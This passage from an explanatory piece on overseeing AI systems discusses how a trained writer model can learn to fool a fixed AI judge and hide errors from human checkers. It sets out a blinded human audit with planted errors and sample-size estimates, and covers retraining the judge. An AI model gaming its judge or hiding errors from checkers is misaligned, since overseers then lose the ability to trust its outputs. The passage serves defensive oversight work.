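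Feedback after the outcome also doesn't reveal harm from decisions not to act. In the experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, and a council that wrongly rejected electric buses might never discover its mistake. Even when the council acts, good advice can be followed by a bad result, so one outcome is weak evidence of a report's quality.

### Check the judge again after training

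A judge that doesn't change can still become less accurate as the writer learns. Kenton and colleagues saw this in their baseline. They measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In the earlier hypothetical example, where training raises the judge's false positive rate from 40% to 65%, the coefficient would fall from 0.53 to 0.31.

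A new human check can follow four steps:

1. Collect outputs from the old and new versions on fresh requests, mix them, and hide which version wrote each one.
2. Give the human checkers the sources and more time than the judge had.
3. Hide some claims with known answers among the rest, to measure how many errors the checkers miss.
4. Calculate the judge's error rates separately for each version.

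Step 3 tests whether the checkers are paying attention, but planted errors may be easier to find than errors a model has learned to hide. Wen and colleagues found this to be true for the probe they tested.

A developer needs about 60 wrong outputs from each version for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of outputs are wrong, that means checking about 150 outputs from each version. Detecting a smaller change requires far more.

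Checking during training is also better than checking only at the end, since reward hacking can start early, as it did in the baseline. Huang and colleagues use a similar rule for their benchmark, which they plan to update mainly with model reviewers. Experts will recheck the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, in case it has drifted towards the models' tendencies.

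The developer can also retrain the judge on the new verdicts to help correct its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their judge in every round on solutions from the latest writer and earlier ones, and it became harder to fool. But if the writer is then trained further, it may learn to exploit the new judge's weaknesses, so the developer has to check again. Errors that the human checkers also miss will remain, and retraining on the checkers' verdicts would teach the judge to accept them.
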